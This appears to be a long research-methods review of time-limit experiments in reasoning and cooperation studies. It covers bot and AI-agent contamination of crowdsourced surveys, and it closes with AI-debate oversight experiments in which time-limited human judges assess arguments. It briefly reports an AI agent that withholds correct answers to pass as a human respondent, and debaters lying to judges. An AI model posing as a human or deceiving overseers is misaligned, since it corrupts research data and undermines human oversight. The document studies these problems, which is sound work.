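Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, similarly complain that Westwood did not release the agent's code. They add that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks accounts over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their distinction is sound, but it doesn't cover a real person with an established account who lets an agent do the work.

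Mechanical Turk did much worse than Prolific in the preprints. Gordon and colleagues also found that the flagged responses showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI agents they tested did better than people on nearly all measures, so they concluded that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. A script that clicks at random weakens the effect of a deadline just as a careless person does, but a capable agent is a worse problem because it answers correctly. Gordon told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that the situation was changing too quickly to predict even a couple of months ahead, so these estimates may already be too low.

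Unusual response times are a poor reason to exclude a crowdworker as a suspected bot, and normal ones don't guarantee that a crowdworker is human. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because the response times had an unusual pattern. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov compared those response times with data from a similar task that people had done offline, and showed that such patterns don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), but they also present videos of bots completing three typical behavioural experiments.

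Checks on written text have a different weakness. Their flags are less reliable when fewer people cheat. Prolific reports in *Introducing authenticity checks* that 98.7 percent of the answers its check flags as AI-generated really are, and that it wrongly flags 0.6 percent of genuine ones. Suppose the check catches 80 percent of AI-written answers. If 90 people in a sample of 1,000 use AI, it will flag 72 of them and about 5 honest people. If only 10 use AI, it will flag 8 of them and about 6 honest people, so nearly half of the flags will be wrong. The check also needs free text, so it doesn't work for studies that have only multiple-choice questions.

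### When a deadline blocks outside help

Outside help that is equally common in both groups makes a deadline's effect look smaller. It is a bigger problem if the deadline stops people from getting help while the control group still has time to get it. Suppose people working alone solve a share a of the problems, with or without a deadline, and a share s of the control group gets help and answers everything correctly. The deadline will then appear to lower accuracy by s(1 − a), even though it has no effect on thinking.

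The table sets a at 45 percent, about the accuracy of Isler and Yilmaz's control group. The rates of help are the 9 percent from the keystroke study, the 34 percent who said they used AI, and 24 percent. Rilla and colleagues cite the 24 percent figure as the highest rate of AI use that other researchers found among crowdworkers explicitly asked not to use it.

| Share of the control group that gets help | Control accuracy | Accuracy with a deadline | Apparent loss |
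|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| 9% | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| 24% | 58% | 45% | 13 points |
| 34% | 64% | 45% | 19 points |

With help at 24 percent, the false effect is nearly as large as the 14 points that Isler and Yilmaz measured with their 5-second limit. Their result probably has a different cause, though, because they published it before ChatGPT existed. People could already have searched for the CRT answers, but the 20-second delay would have given them more time to do so, and accuracy didn't rise. The memory tasks also lowered accuracy, even though they left people free to take as long as they liked. Someone who repeats the experiment today can't assume that help isn't the cause.

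People looked up answers long before chatbots existed. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) report that researchers have found search rates of up to 41 percent in surveys of factual knowledge. Money isn't the only reason people cheat. In *Uncontrolled Web-Based Administration of Surveys on Factual Health-Related Knowledge*, Domnich, Panatto and colleagues (2015) gave unpaid students in Genoa an online nutrition quiz with 20 true-or-false questions and 10 obscure ones that laypeople could hardly answer without searching. Half of the students had a 15-minute limit for all 30 questions.

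The 31 students without a time limit averaged 16.5 correct answers on the true-or-false questions, compared with 15.3 for the 32 with a limit (d = 0.67). Looking up answers was apparently about as common in both groups, so it may not explain the difference. On the obscure questions, 23 percent of the students without a limit and 19 percent of those with one scored 5 or more out of 10, while none of the 15 other students who took that part under supervision scored above 4. With so few students, however, the true difference in how many searched could be 20 percentage points in either direction.

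This limit was too generous to show whether a tight deadline would stop people from searching. Students without a limit took a median of 7.8 minutes, about half the time the others were allowed. Domnich and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who searched often needed less than 30 seconds per question. A limit of 5 or 10 seconds should block most searches, because the worker has to copy or photograph the question, read the reply and choose an option. A 30-second limit probably won't, and an AI agent already running in the browser might answer in time even under the shorter limits.

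The obscure questions would be useful in any experiment with a deadline. If an experimenter adds a few to both conditions and the control group gets more of them right, outside help probably explains part of the difference on the other questions too. These questions can detect people who search or ask a chatbot, but not an agent like Westwood's that withholds correct answers.

Showing the questions as images and blocking copying in every condition slows cheating but doesn't prevent it, since chatbots can read photographs and screenshots. A memory task is a useful second manipulation because it doesn't limit the time for getting help. If a deadline and a memory task both lower accuracy on the same questions, having less time to get help can't be the whole explanation. If only the deadline lowers accuracy, it may have done so by preventing participants from getting help, although memory tasks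 generally have smaller effects anyway.

### How well crowd results match laboratory results

Crowdworkers reproduce many classic findings. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found effects of defaults and framing on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific, though the sizes of these effects differed greatly. They also note that some earlier comparisons of online and other samples found only small differences in effect sizes. In Litman's research, even Mechanical Turk workers with a history of bad data showed a well-known bias, guessing a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a lower number.

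The few comparisons of ways to limit deliberation are rougher because the experiments used different questions. Having to remember four dots lowered accuracy on the bat-and-ball problem by 20 percentage points among Johnson and colleagues' students, but by only 6 points across five problems among Isler and Yilmaz's crowdworkers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the student comparison included fewer than 60 people and the 20-point estimate could be off by 17 points in either direction. Accuracy on arithmetic and pattern problems fell by only about 2 points when Deck and colleagues' students had to remember dots. These studies don't consistently show that a memory load affects crowdworkers less than students.

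Bouwmeester and colleagues' students, who had an experimenter nearby, missed a 10-second limit more often than Isler and Yilmaz's crowdworkers did, so an experimenter's presence doesn't guarantee compliance. The different tasks and the crowdworkers' bonus for following instructions may explain the gap better than the setting does.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of who takes part. Clifford and Jerit (2014), in *Is There a Cost to Convenience?*, ran one of the first experiments to compare how respondents behave in a laboratory and online. Smith and colleagues report that when researchers have randomly assigned people to one setting or the other, those online have sometimes scored higher on factual questions, which suggests that they looked up answers. Adding a deadline to such an experiment would give four groups, with and without a time limit in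 each setting. If the deadline lowered accuracy much more online than in the laboratory, where nobody can use a phone, the difference would measure how much outside help the deadline had blocked.

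## Checking the data: missed deadlines, dropout and whether thinking changed

Experimenters often discard answers that arrive after the deadline, but this can create an effect where there is none. When 21 laboratories tested whether time pressure makes people give more money to a common fund, hurried students gave about 10 percentage points more if the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time rule, but no more if they included everyone. Dropout can cause the same bias. It is also hard to check whether a manipulation reduced deliberation, because people's reports of how they thought can be badly wrong.

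### How discarding late answers creates a false effect

Suppose half of the participants answer quickly and get 40 percent of the questions right, while the other half answer slowly and get 70 percent right. Suppose also that the quick participants meet the deadline, the slow ones ignore it, and everyone gives the answer they would have given without it.

| | Control | Deadline | Apparent effect |
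|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Late answers dropped | 55% | 40% | −15 points |

Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of quick and slow people. Dropping late answers removes slow people from the deadline group only, because the control group has no deadline to miss. If the quick people were also more accurate, perhaps because they had practised such problems, dropping late answers would make the deadline seem to raise accuracy.

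Dropping equally slow answers from the control group doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose half of the slow people speed up enough to meet the deadline and are still 70 percent accurate. The answers given in time are then 50 percent correct in the deadline group but 40 percent correct in the control group, so the deadline appears to raise accuracy by 10 points.

The safest main analysis is by intention to treat, which means keeping everyone in their assigned group whether or not they met the deadline. It measures the effect of imposing a deadline, which may be much smaller than the effect of answering in time if many people ignore the deadline. If nobody hurries, the analysis will correctly show that the deadline had no effect, but the experiment won't have tested whether deliberation matters.

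This problem is smaller in two-response experiments. If a first answer is late, the experimenter can also drop the second answer to that question and still compare answers from the same people. The result then applies only to the questions that people could answer in time, which are probably the easier ones.

### Estimating the effect on people who met the limit

Some researchers want to know how much the deadline affected the people who obeyed it. A standard estimate divides the effect on the whole group by the difference in compliance:

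effect on compliers = (difference in average accuracy) / (difference in the share answering within the limit).

For example, suppose a deadline lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points, and 70 percent of the deadline group but only 10 percent of the control group answer within the limit. The deadline moved 60 percent of people from slow to fast answers. If it affected nobody else, those people's accuracy fell by an average of 6 / 0.6 = 10 points.

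This estimate assumes that the deadline affects answers only by getting people to respond within the limit, which is doubtful. Someone who would normally take 20 seconds, but sees the clock and answers after 11, has missed a 10-second limit and still deliberated less. If this makes the answer worse, the formula counts the harm as an effect on the people who answered in time.

Isler and Yilmaz's experiment with a 5-second limit shows how wrong the result can be. The limit lowered accuracy by 14 points, and people met it on 30 percent of questions. Even if nobody in the control group would have answered that fast, the formula gives a loss of 14 / 0.3 = 47 points. But the control group was only 45 percent accurate, so people who met the limit could have lost 47 points only if they would have been more accurate than average without it and got almost everything wrong with it. The limit must have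 affected late answers too, most of which were still much faster than the control group's.

### The dispute over cooperation under time pressure

In the 2012 cooperation experiments by Rand and colleagues, some players had to decide within 10 seconds how much to put into the common fund, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. About half of the hurried players missed the deadline, and the researchers excluded them. In the experiment with students, the remaining hurried players contributed 15.3 percentage points more than those who waited.

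Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, objected that excluding late players had produced this result. They ran five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, and none confirmed the result. When everyone was included, neither original time-pressure experiment showed a significant difference on its own, although the two combined did.

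Bouwmeester and colleagues ran their replication with 3,596 students in 21 laboratories. The table gives the extra contribution under time pressure in percentage points, with 95 percent ranges where available. It also includes the 2018 experiment by Isler and colleagues, in which penalties and practice made about 90 percent of people obey the time limits.

| | Rule-breakers excluded | Everyone included |
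|---|---|---|
| Original experiment with students | 15.3 | 8.6 (−1.8 to 19.0) |
| 21 laboratories | 10.4 | −0.4 (−2.6 to 1.9) |
| Isler and colleagues, original instructions | 7.1 (−0.8 to 15.0) | 7.4 (−0.2 to 15.1) |

Excluding students who broke the timing rules made a large difference in the 21 laboratories, where two thirds of the students under time pressure missed the deadline. The next table combines the laboratories' published averages to show the share of their money that students contributed, by how fast they decided.

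| | Within 10 seconds | Longer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to hurry | 69% (618 students) | 56% (1,186) | 61% (1,804) |
| Told to wait | 72% (134) | 61% (1,658) | 62% (1,792) |

Students who decided quickly gave more, whether they had been told to hurry or to wait. The instruction changed the overall average by less than a point. Excluding students who broke the time rule means comparing the quick students in the hurried group (69 percent) with the slow students in the waiting group (61 percent). These students would give different amounts even if the instruction had no effect. In Copenhagen, students told to hurry gave 7.5 points less than those told to wait, but 13.3 points more after the exclusions.

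According to Medical Xpress (2017), Rand acknowledged that the replication was consistent with either a true effect or selection bias, and offered further analyses in favour of a true effect. But the overall average did not rise, so if hurrying made the third of students who met the deadline give 10 points more, it must have made the two thirds who missed it give about 6 points less. Selection bias is a simpler explanation than such a drop, which Bouwmeester and colleagues say is possible in principle but would require the late students to have become even more deliberate than those who waited.

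The replication doesn't rule out a smaller effect. About 34 percent of hurried students decided within 10 seconds, compared with 7.5 percent of those told to wait. The formula for compliers therefore gives an effect of −1.4 points, with a rough range of −10 to +7.

The 2018 experiment avoids the dispute about exclusions, but its evidence for an effect is modest. With the original instructions, the researchers report a significant difference in a rank-based test (p = 0.025), although the 95 percent range for the average difference just includes zero. The difference was −0.5 points with longer, more analytical instructions, which they expected to remove the effect, and 4.8 points with an interactive calculator. Across all three versions, hurried people gave about 4 points more, with a range of roughly 0 to 8.

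Isler and colleagues (2021) found slightly lower contributions with a 5-second limit, but only in a version of the game where players decided how much to withdraw from a full fund. When players put money in, as in Rand's experiments, the limit made no difference to the average contribution.

*The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 cooperation experiments that used several ways of encouraging intuition. There was an overall effect, but it was no longer discernible without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. A deadline by itself probably changes cooperation by a few percentage points at most.

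### Dropout

Dropout can bias an experiment in the same way as excluding answers. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, 4 of 411 people left the control groups and 5 of 410 left the two deadline groups. But 23 of 440 left the groups that had to remember dots, and 194 of 598 left the groups that had to write eight sentences about a time when intuition or reasoning had worked well. The researchers recruited more people until each writing group had about 200 complete submissions. This restored the sample size but didn't remove the bias, because the replacements were also people willing to finish.

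An experimenter can check how much dropout could change the result by making the most extreme assumptions, in each direction, about how the people who dropped out would have answered. Among people who finished, those remembering four dots got 39 percent of the problems right, 6 points below the control group's 45 percent.

| Assumption about the people who left | Four dots | Control | Difference |
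|---|---|---|---|
| Memory group all wrong, control group all right | 37% | 45% | −9 points |
| Memory group all right, control group all wrong | 42% | 44% | −2 points |

The memory task still appears harmful under the most favourable assumption, although chance adds further uncertainty. The same calculation for the group that wrote about intuition gives a wide range, from −16 to +17 points, because a third of the group left. Those who finished scored about the same as the control group, but we can infer little from this about the effect on everyone assigned to the task.

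As Isler and Yilmaz argue, comparing the two writing groups is more reasonable because about a third of people dropped out of each. Similar dropout rates make bias less likely but don't rule it out, because a task about intuition might put off different people than a task about reasoning would.

Unanswered questions need the same treatment. If the software closes each question at the deadline, the slow half in the first example never answers. The deadline group's true accuracy could be from 20 percent, if every missing answer would have been wrong, to 70 percent, if every one would have been right. Since the control group is 55 percent accurate, the effect could be from −35 to +15 points. Counting missing answers as wrong is legitimate if the experimenter wants to know how many questions people can answer in time, but not if the experimenter wants to know what they would have answered.

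The software should record each person's condition as soon as it assigns them, or the experimenter won't know who left which group. Assigning people as late as possible also helps. If everyone reads the general instructions and does the common practice questions first, those who dislike the study can leave before they belong to any group.

### Response times and lure problems

A deadline may not reduce deliberation even if everyone meets it and nobody drops out. Experimenters therefore add a manipulation check, which measures whether the manipulation had its intended effect. The easiest check is response time. In Isler and colleagues' 2018 experiment, hurried people took 6.9 seconds on average to decide, and people told to wait took 32.9 seconds. The instructions changed how long people took, but those told to wait may have decided early and then let the time pass.

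Response time is an even weaker check on a memory task, which can make people either slower or faster while it reduces deliberation.

Comparing performance on problems with lures (tempting wrong answers) and matched problems without them gives better evidence of whether thinking changed. If the main question has no correct answer, such as how much to give to charity, the experimenter could include some of these problems under the same deadline.

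The result of this check may not carry over to the main question. A 10-second limit can stop someone from solving the bat-and-ball problem but leave plenty of time to decide whether to give away £1. The check can also affect later answers, because someone who has just discovered that the obvious answer, 10 pence, is wrong may become more suspicious of the next question. It is therefore better to run the check last or with separate participants.

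Analysing only the people for whom the check suggests that the manipulation worked creates the same bias as dropping late answers, because the people who seem to have been hurried in one group may differ in ability from everyone in the other. Researchers should use the check to describe the groups, not to exclude people from them.

### What people report about their own thinking

Experimenters often ask people how they reached their answers. After the test, Isler and Yilmaz had participants rate from 0 to 10 how much they had relied on reason, and how much on feelings or gut reactions. The researchers reversed the second rating and averaged the two to get a reflection score, which had a correlation of 0.40 with the number of correct answers. The table compares the effects of several conditions on the reflection score and the number of correct answers, in standard deviations from the control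 group.

| Condition | Correct answers (d) | Self-reported reflection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-second limit | −0.46 | −0.80 |
| 10-second limit | −0.38 | −0.62 |
| Remembering four dots | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Remembering five dots | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Instruction to rely on emotion | −0.53 | −1.65 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Writing about successful intuition | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Short debiasing training | 0.31 | 0.01 |

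People who had to remember dots were less accurate but didn't report reflecting significantly less. People told to rely on reason reported much more reflection but were no more accurate than the control group. The memory task worked and the instruction apparently did nothing, but an experimenter who relied on self-reports would have concluded the opposite.

The two-response groups also gave misleading reports of their own thinking. They rated it only after their second, unhurried answers, which were about as accurate as the control group's, but they reported less reflection than the control group (d of about −0.55). They may have been describing their hurried first answers, or remembering being told to be quick.

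A change in self-reports under a deadline isn't strong evidence that people deliberated less. People who have just watched a clock and read "Be quick!" have good reason to say that they relied on gut feeling, whether or not they did. The instruction to rely on reason also changed self-reports a lot without changing accuracy. Isler and Yilmaz are therefore too generous in concluding that self-reports are suitable checks for deadlines because a deadline lowered both measures.

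Finding no change in reported deliberation is a little more informative when the instructions strongly suggest a change. In the 2021 study by Isler and colleagues, hurried participants reported about as much deliberation as people without a time limit. This gave the researchers reasonable grounds to try a shorter limit, but it didn't prove that the 10-second limit had failed. The memory groups' reports didn't change either, even though their accuracy fell.

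### Answers that people think are wanted

Participants may guess what the experimenter expects and try to provide it, which psychologists call a demand effect. If a study says that intuition leads to good decisions and then asks for a donation, a cooperative participant may give what an intuitive person is supposed to give. Demand effects may explain why the six experiments with emotion instructions stand out in Kvarven and colleagues' analysis, though emotion may also actually affect generosity.

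Isler and Yilmaz looked for a related tendency with a questionnaire that measures how favourably people present themselves. People who scored higher reported slightly more reflection but got slightly fewer problems right. Isler and Yilmaz call this weak but suggestive evidence that people exaggerate their reflection to look good. The correlations were no larger than 0.06 in either direction, far too small to explain most of the gap between reported reflection and performance. But the questionnaire measures a general habit, and someone without that habit may still follow a strong hint in the instructions.

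Time pressure may make people present themselves more favourably. Isler and Yilmaz cite an experiment by Protzko and colleagues, who found that it increased socially desirable answers. For example, hurried people might be more likely to deny that they ever resent not getting their way. If so, experimenters can't assume that a fast answer about prejudice or honesty shows what someone really thinks. People are well practised at giving respectable answers, and may need to deliberate before they admit something unflattering.

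Isler and Yilmaz suggest that the deadline in that experiment limited reflection, as intended, and that more desirable answers were a by-product. The two explanations are compatible, because a favourable self-description can be an intuitive answer. In their own experiment, scores on the self-presentation questionnaire didn't differ significantly between conditions, but people filled it in at the end without time pressure, when any effect could have worn off.

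The finding also makes generosity under a deadline harder to interpret. If hurried people gave more, they might have done so because giving looks good rather than because they are intuitively kind. An experimenter could test this by varying whether anyone can learn what a participant gave. If the deadline increased giving only when others could see it, concern for appearances would be the likelier explanation.

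Some precautions take little effort. Participants in the 21 laboratories didn't know that another condition existed, and the researchers asked them afterwards whether they had guessed the hypothesis. An experimenter can also describe the deadline condition to separate people and ask them to predict how it would change the answers. If they predict the result that the experiment found, the participants could have been doing what they thought was expected, though the prediction may just be correct. Deliberate pretence is less likely with memory tasks, because people who remembered dots didn't report thinking differently.

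### How a single process can produce fast errors

A deadline can produce more wrong answers, including more lure answers, without switching people from one kind of thinking to another. Evidence-accumulation models show how this can happen. In the best-known one, the drift diffusion model, a person repeatedly samples noisy information about two options and chooses one when the evidence for it reaches a threshold (Hu, Leppänen and Franco, 2025, *Intuition in Decision Making*). Somebody in a hurry can lower the threshold and decide on less evidence.

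Let v be the average amount by which the evidence moves towards the right answer each second, and a the amount needed for a decision. If the evidence starts midway between the options and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va)).

In an invented problem with v = 0.25, people with a threshold of 3 are right 82 percent of the time and take 7.6 seconds on average. With a threshold of 1.5, they are right 68 percent of the time and take 2.1 seconds. They weigh the same kind of evidence in the same way at the lower threshold, but stop earlier, when noise is more likely to have misled them.

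The evidence can also start closer to one option. Suppose it starts 0.75 of a unit towards the lure.

| Threshold | Correct, neutral start | Correct, start towards the lure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (unhurried) | 82% | 71% |
| 1.5 (hurried) | 68% | 40% |

The lure's head start takes it a quarter of the way to the high threshold but halfway to the low one, where most people choose the lure. This weakens Evans and Stanovich's argument that a deadline which moves people towards a specific bias must have removed a separate kind of thinking, because a single process with a head start for the lure produces the same result.

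Under this model, hurrying may change the amount of thinking without changing its kind, but it's unclear whether the model describes people solving the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who sets up the equation isn't obviously sampling noisy evidence, and may go from being sure of 10 pence to being sure of 5 pence in one step. Researchers also usually fit the model to many quick choices by the same person. Hu and colleagues had 122 Prolific participants each accept or reject 200 gambles, whereas most reasoning experiments give each person only a handful of problems.

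Hu and colleagues interpret the starting point as a person's intuition, since it favours one option before the person has gathered any evidence. On this measure, people with high CRT scores relied more on intuition and made better choices than others did. That would be surprising if the CRT mainly measured how well people suppress intuition. But the result depends on treating the starting point as intuition, and other researchers have interpreted it as a belief about what will happen next or a learned association.

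### A test of one process against several

*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) tested more directly whether people use different methods when they deliberate. In an online experiment, 128 people chose between two stocks 60 times. Each time, four experts predicted whether each stock would do well, and participants saw how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to take their time and decide consciously.

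In one of the problems, the most reliable expert recommended both stocks. An expert with a record of 79 percent preferred stock B, while experts with records of 73 and 63 percent preferred stock A. Someone who follows the best expert with a preference chooses B, while someone who either counts recommendations or combines the experts' records correctly chooses A, though A has only about a 55 percent chance of being the better stock.

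Forst and Glöckner compared several step-by-step rules of this kind with parallel constraint satisfaction, a network model that, like drift diffusion, assumes a single process. The stocks and the experts' predictions strengthen or weaken one another simultaneously until the network settles on one stock and the evidence that supports it. The model predicts response times and confidence as well as choices, so the researchers could sometimes distinguish it from a rule that led to the same choice.

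The network model fitted most participants best in both groups. People told to deliberate took much longer, felt they were deciding more consciously, and made better choices, but were no more likely to use step-by-step rules. Their response times and confidence matched the network model more closely than the intuitive group's did. Forst and Glöckner take this as support for the view that intuition and deliberation can be different settings of the same process.

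The result may apply mainly to problems like this one. All the information stayed on the screen in a small table, so participants didn't have to remember intermediate results, whereas people solving the bat-and-ball problem do. The manipulation was also an instruction rather than a deadline, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people run out of time. With about 60 people per group, it could have missed a modest shift towards rules.

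### What a fast answer can show

A fast answer shows that the person could produce it in the time available. Somebody who types "5 cents" within 3 seconds of first seeing the bat-and-ball problem didn't need a minute to work it out, but may have calculated quickly or remembered the answer.

A fast wrong answer has even more possible causes. A person who answers 10 pence may have followed a strong intuition, settled for too little evidence, guessed or read only half of the question. Decisions about cooperation have no wrong answer, but Isler and colleagues note that a quick choice may reflect either intuition or a preference so strong that the person feels no conflict. In an evidence-accumulation model, a strong preference makes evidence build up faster, so a generous person may quickly decide to give without thinking less carefully than someone who hesitates.

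A randomised comparison avoids some of this ambiguity because the experimenter doesn't have to classify each answer. If 55 percent of people choose 10 pence under a deadline and 45 percent choose it without one, the deadline raised the share choosing the lure by an estimated 10 percentage points, though some of that difference may be chance. The estimate is the same whether people lost access to a separate kind of thinking or stopped the same thinking too soon. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter needs a task for which they predict different response times, confidence or patterns of error.

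## Time-limited judges of long texts and AI advice

AI safety researchers also use time limits to keep a judge from fully checking an answer. The judge stands in for people who will have to oversee AI systems on questions they can't settle themselves. In one experiment, crowdworkers had 90 seconds with a story that takes about 20 minutes to read, and seeing written arguments for both possible answers didn't make them more accurate. A limit like this mainly restricts how much people can read, whereas a deadline on the bat-and-ball problem restricts how much they can think. Other researchers have put people under time pressure while an AI system advises them. Hurried people tend to rely on the advice more, and they may also become worse at telling good advice from bad.

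### Judges who know less than the experimenter

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgments of their output, so the systems can learn people's mistakes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected people's direct answers to reflect mostly intuition, and pointed out that some questions need more knowledge or calculation than any judge has. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell suspected debate would improve good judges' verdicts and amplify bad judges' errors, and wanted experiments to test which kind people are. AI systems couldn't yet hold such debates in 2019, so the two researchers proposed using human debaters.

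Nobody can score the judge on the questions that matter most, because nobody knows the right answers. An experiment therefore needs questions that the experimenter and the debaters can answer but the judge can't. The false answer must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check some facts.

In their prototype, Irving and Askell hid information from the judge without a clock. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles that the debaters drew and, at the end, one pixel that each debater chose. The honest debater usually won these informal games. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that fast. An AI system might not find it hard, so time pressure on human debaters could make lies look easier to catch than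 they will be.

A judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to time. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

### Ninety seconds with a 5,000-word story

Long texts are a convenient way to create poorly informed judges, because the answer is in the text but takes a long time to find. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories. In a timed test, Mechanical Turk workers read a question and its four options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had 5 seconds to answer after it disappeared. Five workers tried each question, and on half of the questions most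 of them answered incorrectly. When other workers read the whole text with no time limit, the majority answer of three people was right 93.5 percent of the time. The gap is partly by design, because question writers earned bonuses for questions that people could answer without a time limit but not with one.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used a draft of this collection to test a simple form of debate. They kept the correct answer to each question and one tempting wrong answer. Professional writers who had read the story argued for one of the two answers in up to 500 characters and supported it with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. The writers earned $0.10 for each judge who chose the answer they defended if it was correct, and $0.50 if it was wrong.

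One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes a line about the masters' displeasure and argues that bounty hunters would feel the same way. The opposing writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge can check that in a few seconds by searching the text, but would have to read much of the story to check a claim about its mood.

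The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. When they started the timer, they had 90 seconds to view the story and, in some conditions, the excerpts and arguments. Everything but the question and answers then disappeared, and they had another 30 seconds to choose an answer. Each judge worked in all three conditions over several rounds, but never saw the same question twice. The accuracy ranges in the table are calculated from a published breakdown by type of question.

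| What judges could see | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 65–69% | 69 seconds |
| Story and excerpts | 73–74% | 54 seconds |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 70–71% | 57 seconds |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not, and may have made judgments slightly worse. In each condition, three people judged each of at least 1,472 questions, so chance could shift the difference between two conditions by only about 2 points, or somewhat more because the same workers judged many questions. A large benefit from the arguments is therefore unlikely in this setting.

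Carelessness can't easily explain the result. Parrish and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98 percent approval rate, then gave 400 of them a reading test, which 249 passed. Judges earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so most of their pay depended on accuracy. About one question in ten was a catch trial that an attentive person could answer in the time allowed. In the conditions with excerpts, for example, the wrong answer came with material taken from a different question. The researchers barred the 6.2 percent of workers who had seen at least five catch trials and got fewer than 60 percent of them right. The median score was 88.9 percent.

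The judges did respond to features that have little to do with the truth. When they could see the arguments, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every 10 extra words in its argument, even though longer arguments weren't more likely to be correct. They were also 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer for every extra excerpt.

### Limited access and limited thought

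A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through fewer than 400 words in 90 seconds, less than 8 percent of a 5,000-word story. These judges lacked most of the information, whereas someone facing a deadline on the bat-and-ball problem has all of it but too little time to use it. The judges could not have learned the rest of the story by thinking harder about the part they had read. The same was true of the people who had 7 seconds to read an altered headline and unlimited time to rate it.

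Two results suggest that limited access to the story hindered the judges more than limited thinking time did. Accuracy rose when the excerpts directed them to relevant passages, but it hardly changed when Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot with another 55 workers. Overall, workers were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90, although those who had only the story seem to have gained a little from longer limits.

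The pilot doesn't show that time is unimportant, because even 120 seconds is a tenth of what a reader needs. Most judges in the main experiment answered well before the 90 seconds were up, so a longer limit would have made no difference to them. They also had little financial reason to continue. At the target pay rate, 30 more seconds would have cost a worker about $0.14 in lost earnings from other work, and accuracy would have had to rise by 34 points to make up for it.

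However, the limit did restrict thought about the arguments. Two arguments and the usual number of excerpts, all at their maximum length, come to nearly 400 words and would take the full 90 seconds to read. The arguments alone would take about 40 seconds, yet judges who saw them took only 3 seconds longer than judges who didn't. Unless most arguments were far shorter than the maximum, many judges must have skimmed them, ignored them or spent less time on the story. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them because they were misleading. The experiment therefore shows that arguments don't help a judge who has very little time, but it provides less evidence about a judge who reads them carefully and can't read the story.

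An experimenter can separate the two restrictions by controlling what people see independently of how long they have.

| | Little time to think | Plenty of time to think |
|---|---|---|
| **Excerpts only** | Short deadline after reading the excerpts | No deadline, but no access to the full text |
| **Full text** | Unhurried reading, then a short deadline on each question | Unhurried reading and answering |

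The top right cell best represents an overseer who can think for as long as necessary but can't check everything. The bottom left cell is closest to the deadline experiments with reasoning problems, though here people also have to remember what they read. If the experimenter lets them look back at the text while they answer, the time limit again restricts how much of it they can consult.

### A second round of arguments

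The arguments in the first experiment didn't respond to each other, so a false claim could go unchallenged. In the follow-up *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, allowed more time and chose judges more carefully. From 144 applicants on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, they hired 32 and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot.

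The researchers based the time limit on the pilot, in which judges read the arguments with no time limit and then had up to 5 minutes with the story. Three quarters of the better judges spent at most 101 seconds on the first arguments and at most 195 seconds on the judgment with the story. These times add up to about 5 minutes, so the researchers made that the limit for each judgment in the main experiment. This gave judges ample time for the arguments but only enough to read about a quarter of the story.

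Judges could also decline to answer. Declining was worthwhile for anyone less than 60 percent sure under one set of payments, and less than 75 percent sure under a stricter set. The table shows how often judges were right when they chose an answer.

| Payment and judgment | Story and excerpts | Arguments as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, first judgment | 81% | 78% |
| 60% threshold, second judgment | 81% | 78% |
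| 75% threshold, first judgment | 82% | 82% |
| 75% threshold, second judgment | 83% | 83% |

Judges made their second judgment after the counter-arguments, which made no visible difference. With the lower threshold, arguments again seemed to do slight harm, although this could be due to chance. The stricter payments raised the share of declined questions from about 7 percent to between 20 and 26 percent, and the apparent harm disappeared. The published statistics imply that the main analysis included only 13 judges, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

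The arguments still didn't help when the time limit was more generous and the judges were better, which makes the 90-second limit a less likely explanation for the first result. The questions may be part of the problem. Parrish and colleagues examined a sample and found that some questions required interpretation and had two answers that were both defensible to a degree, so more time for debate couldn't settle them.

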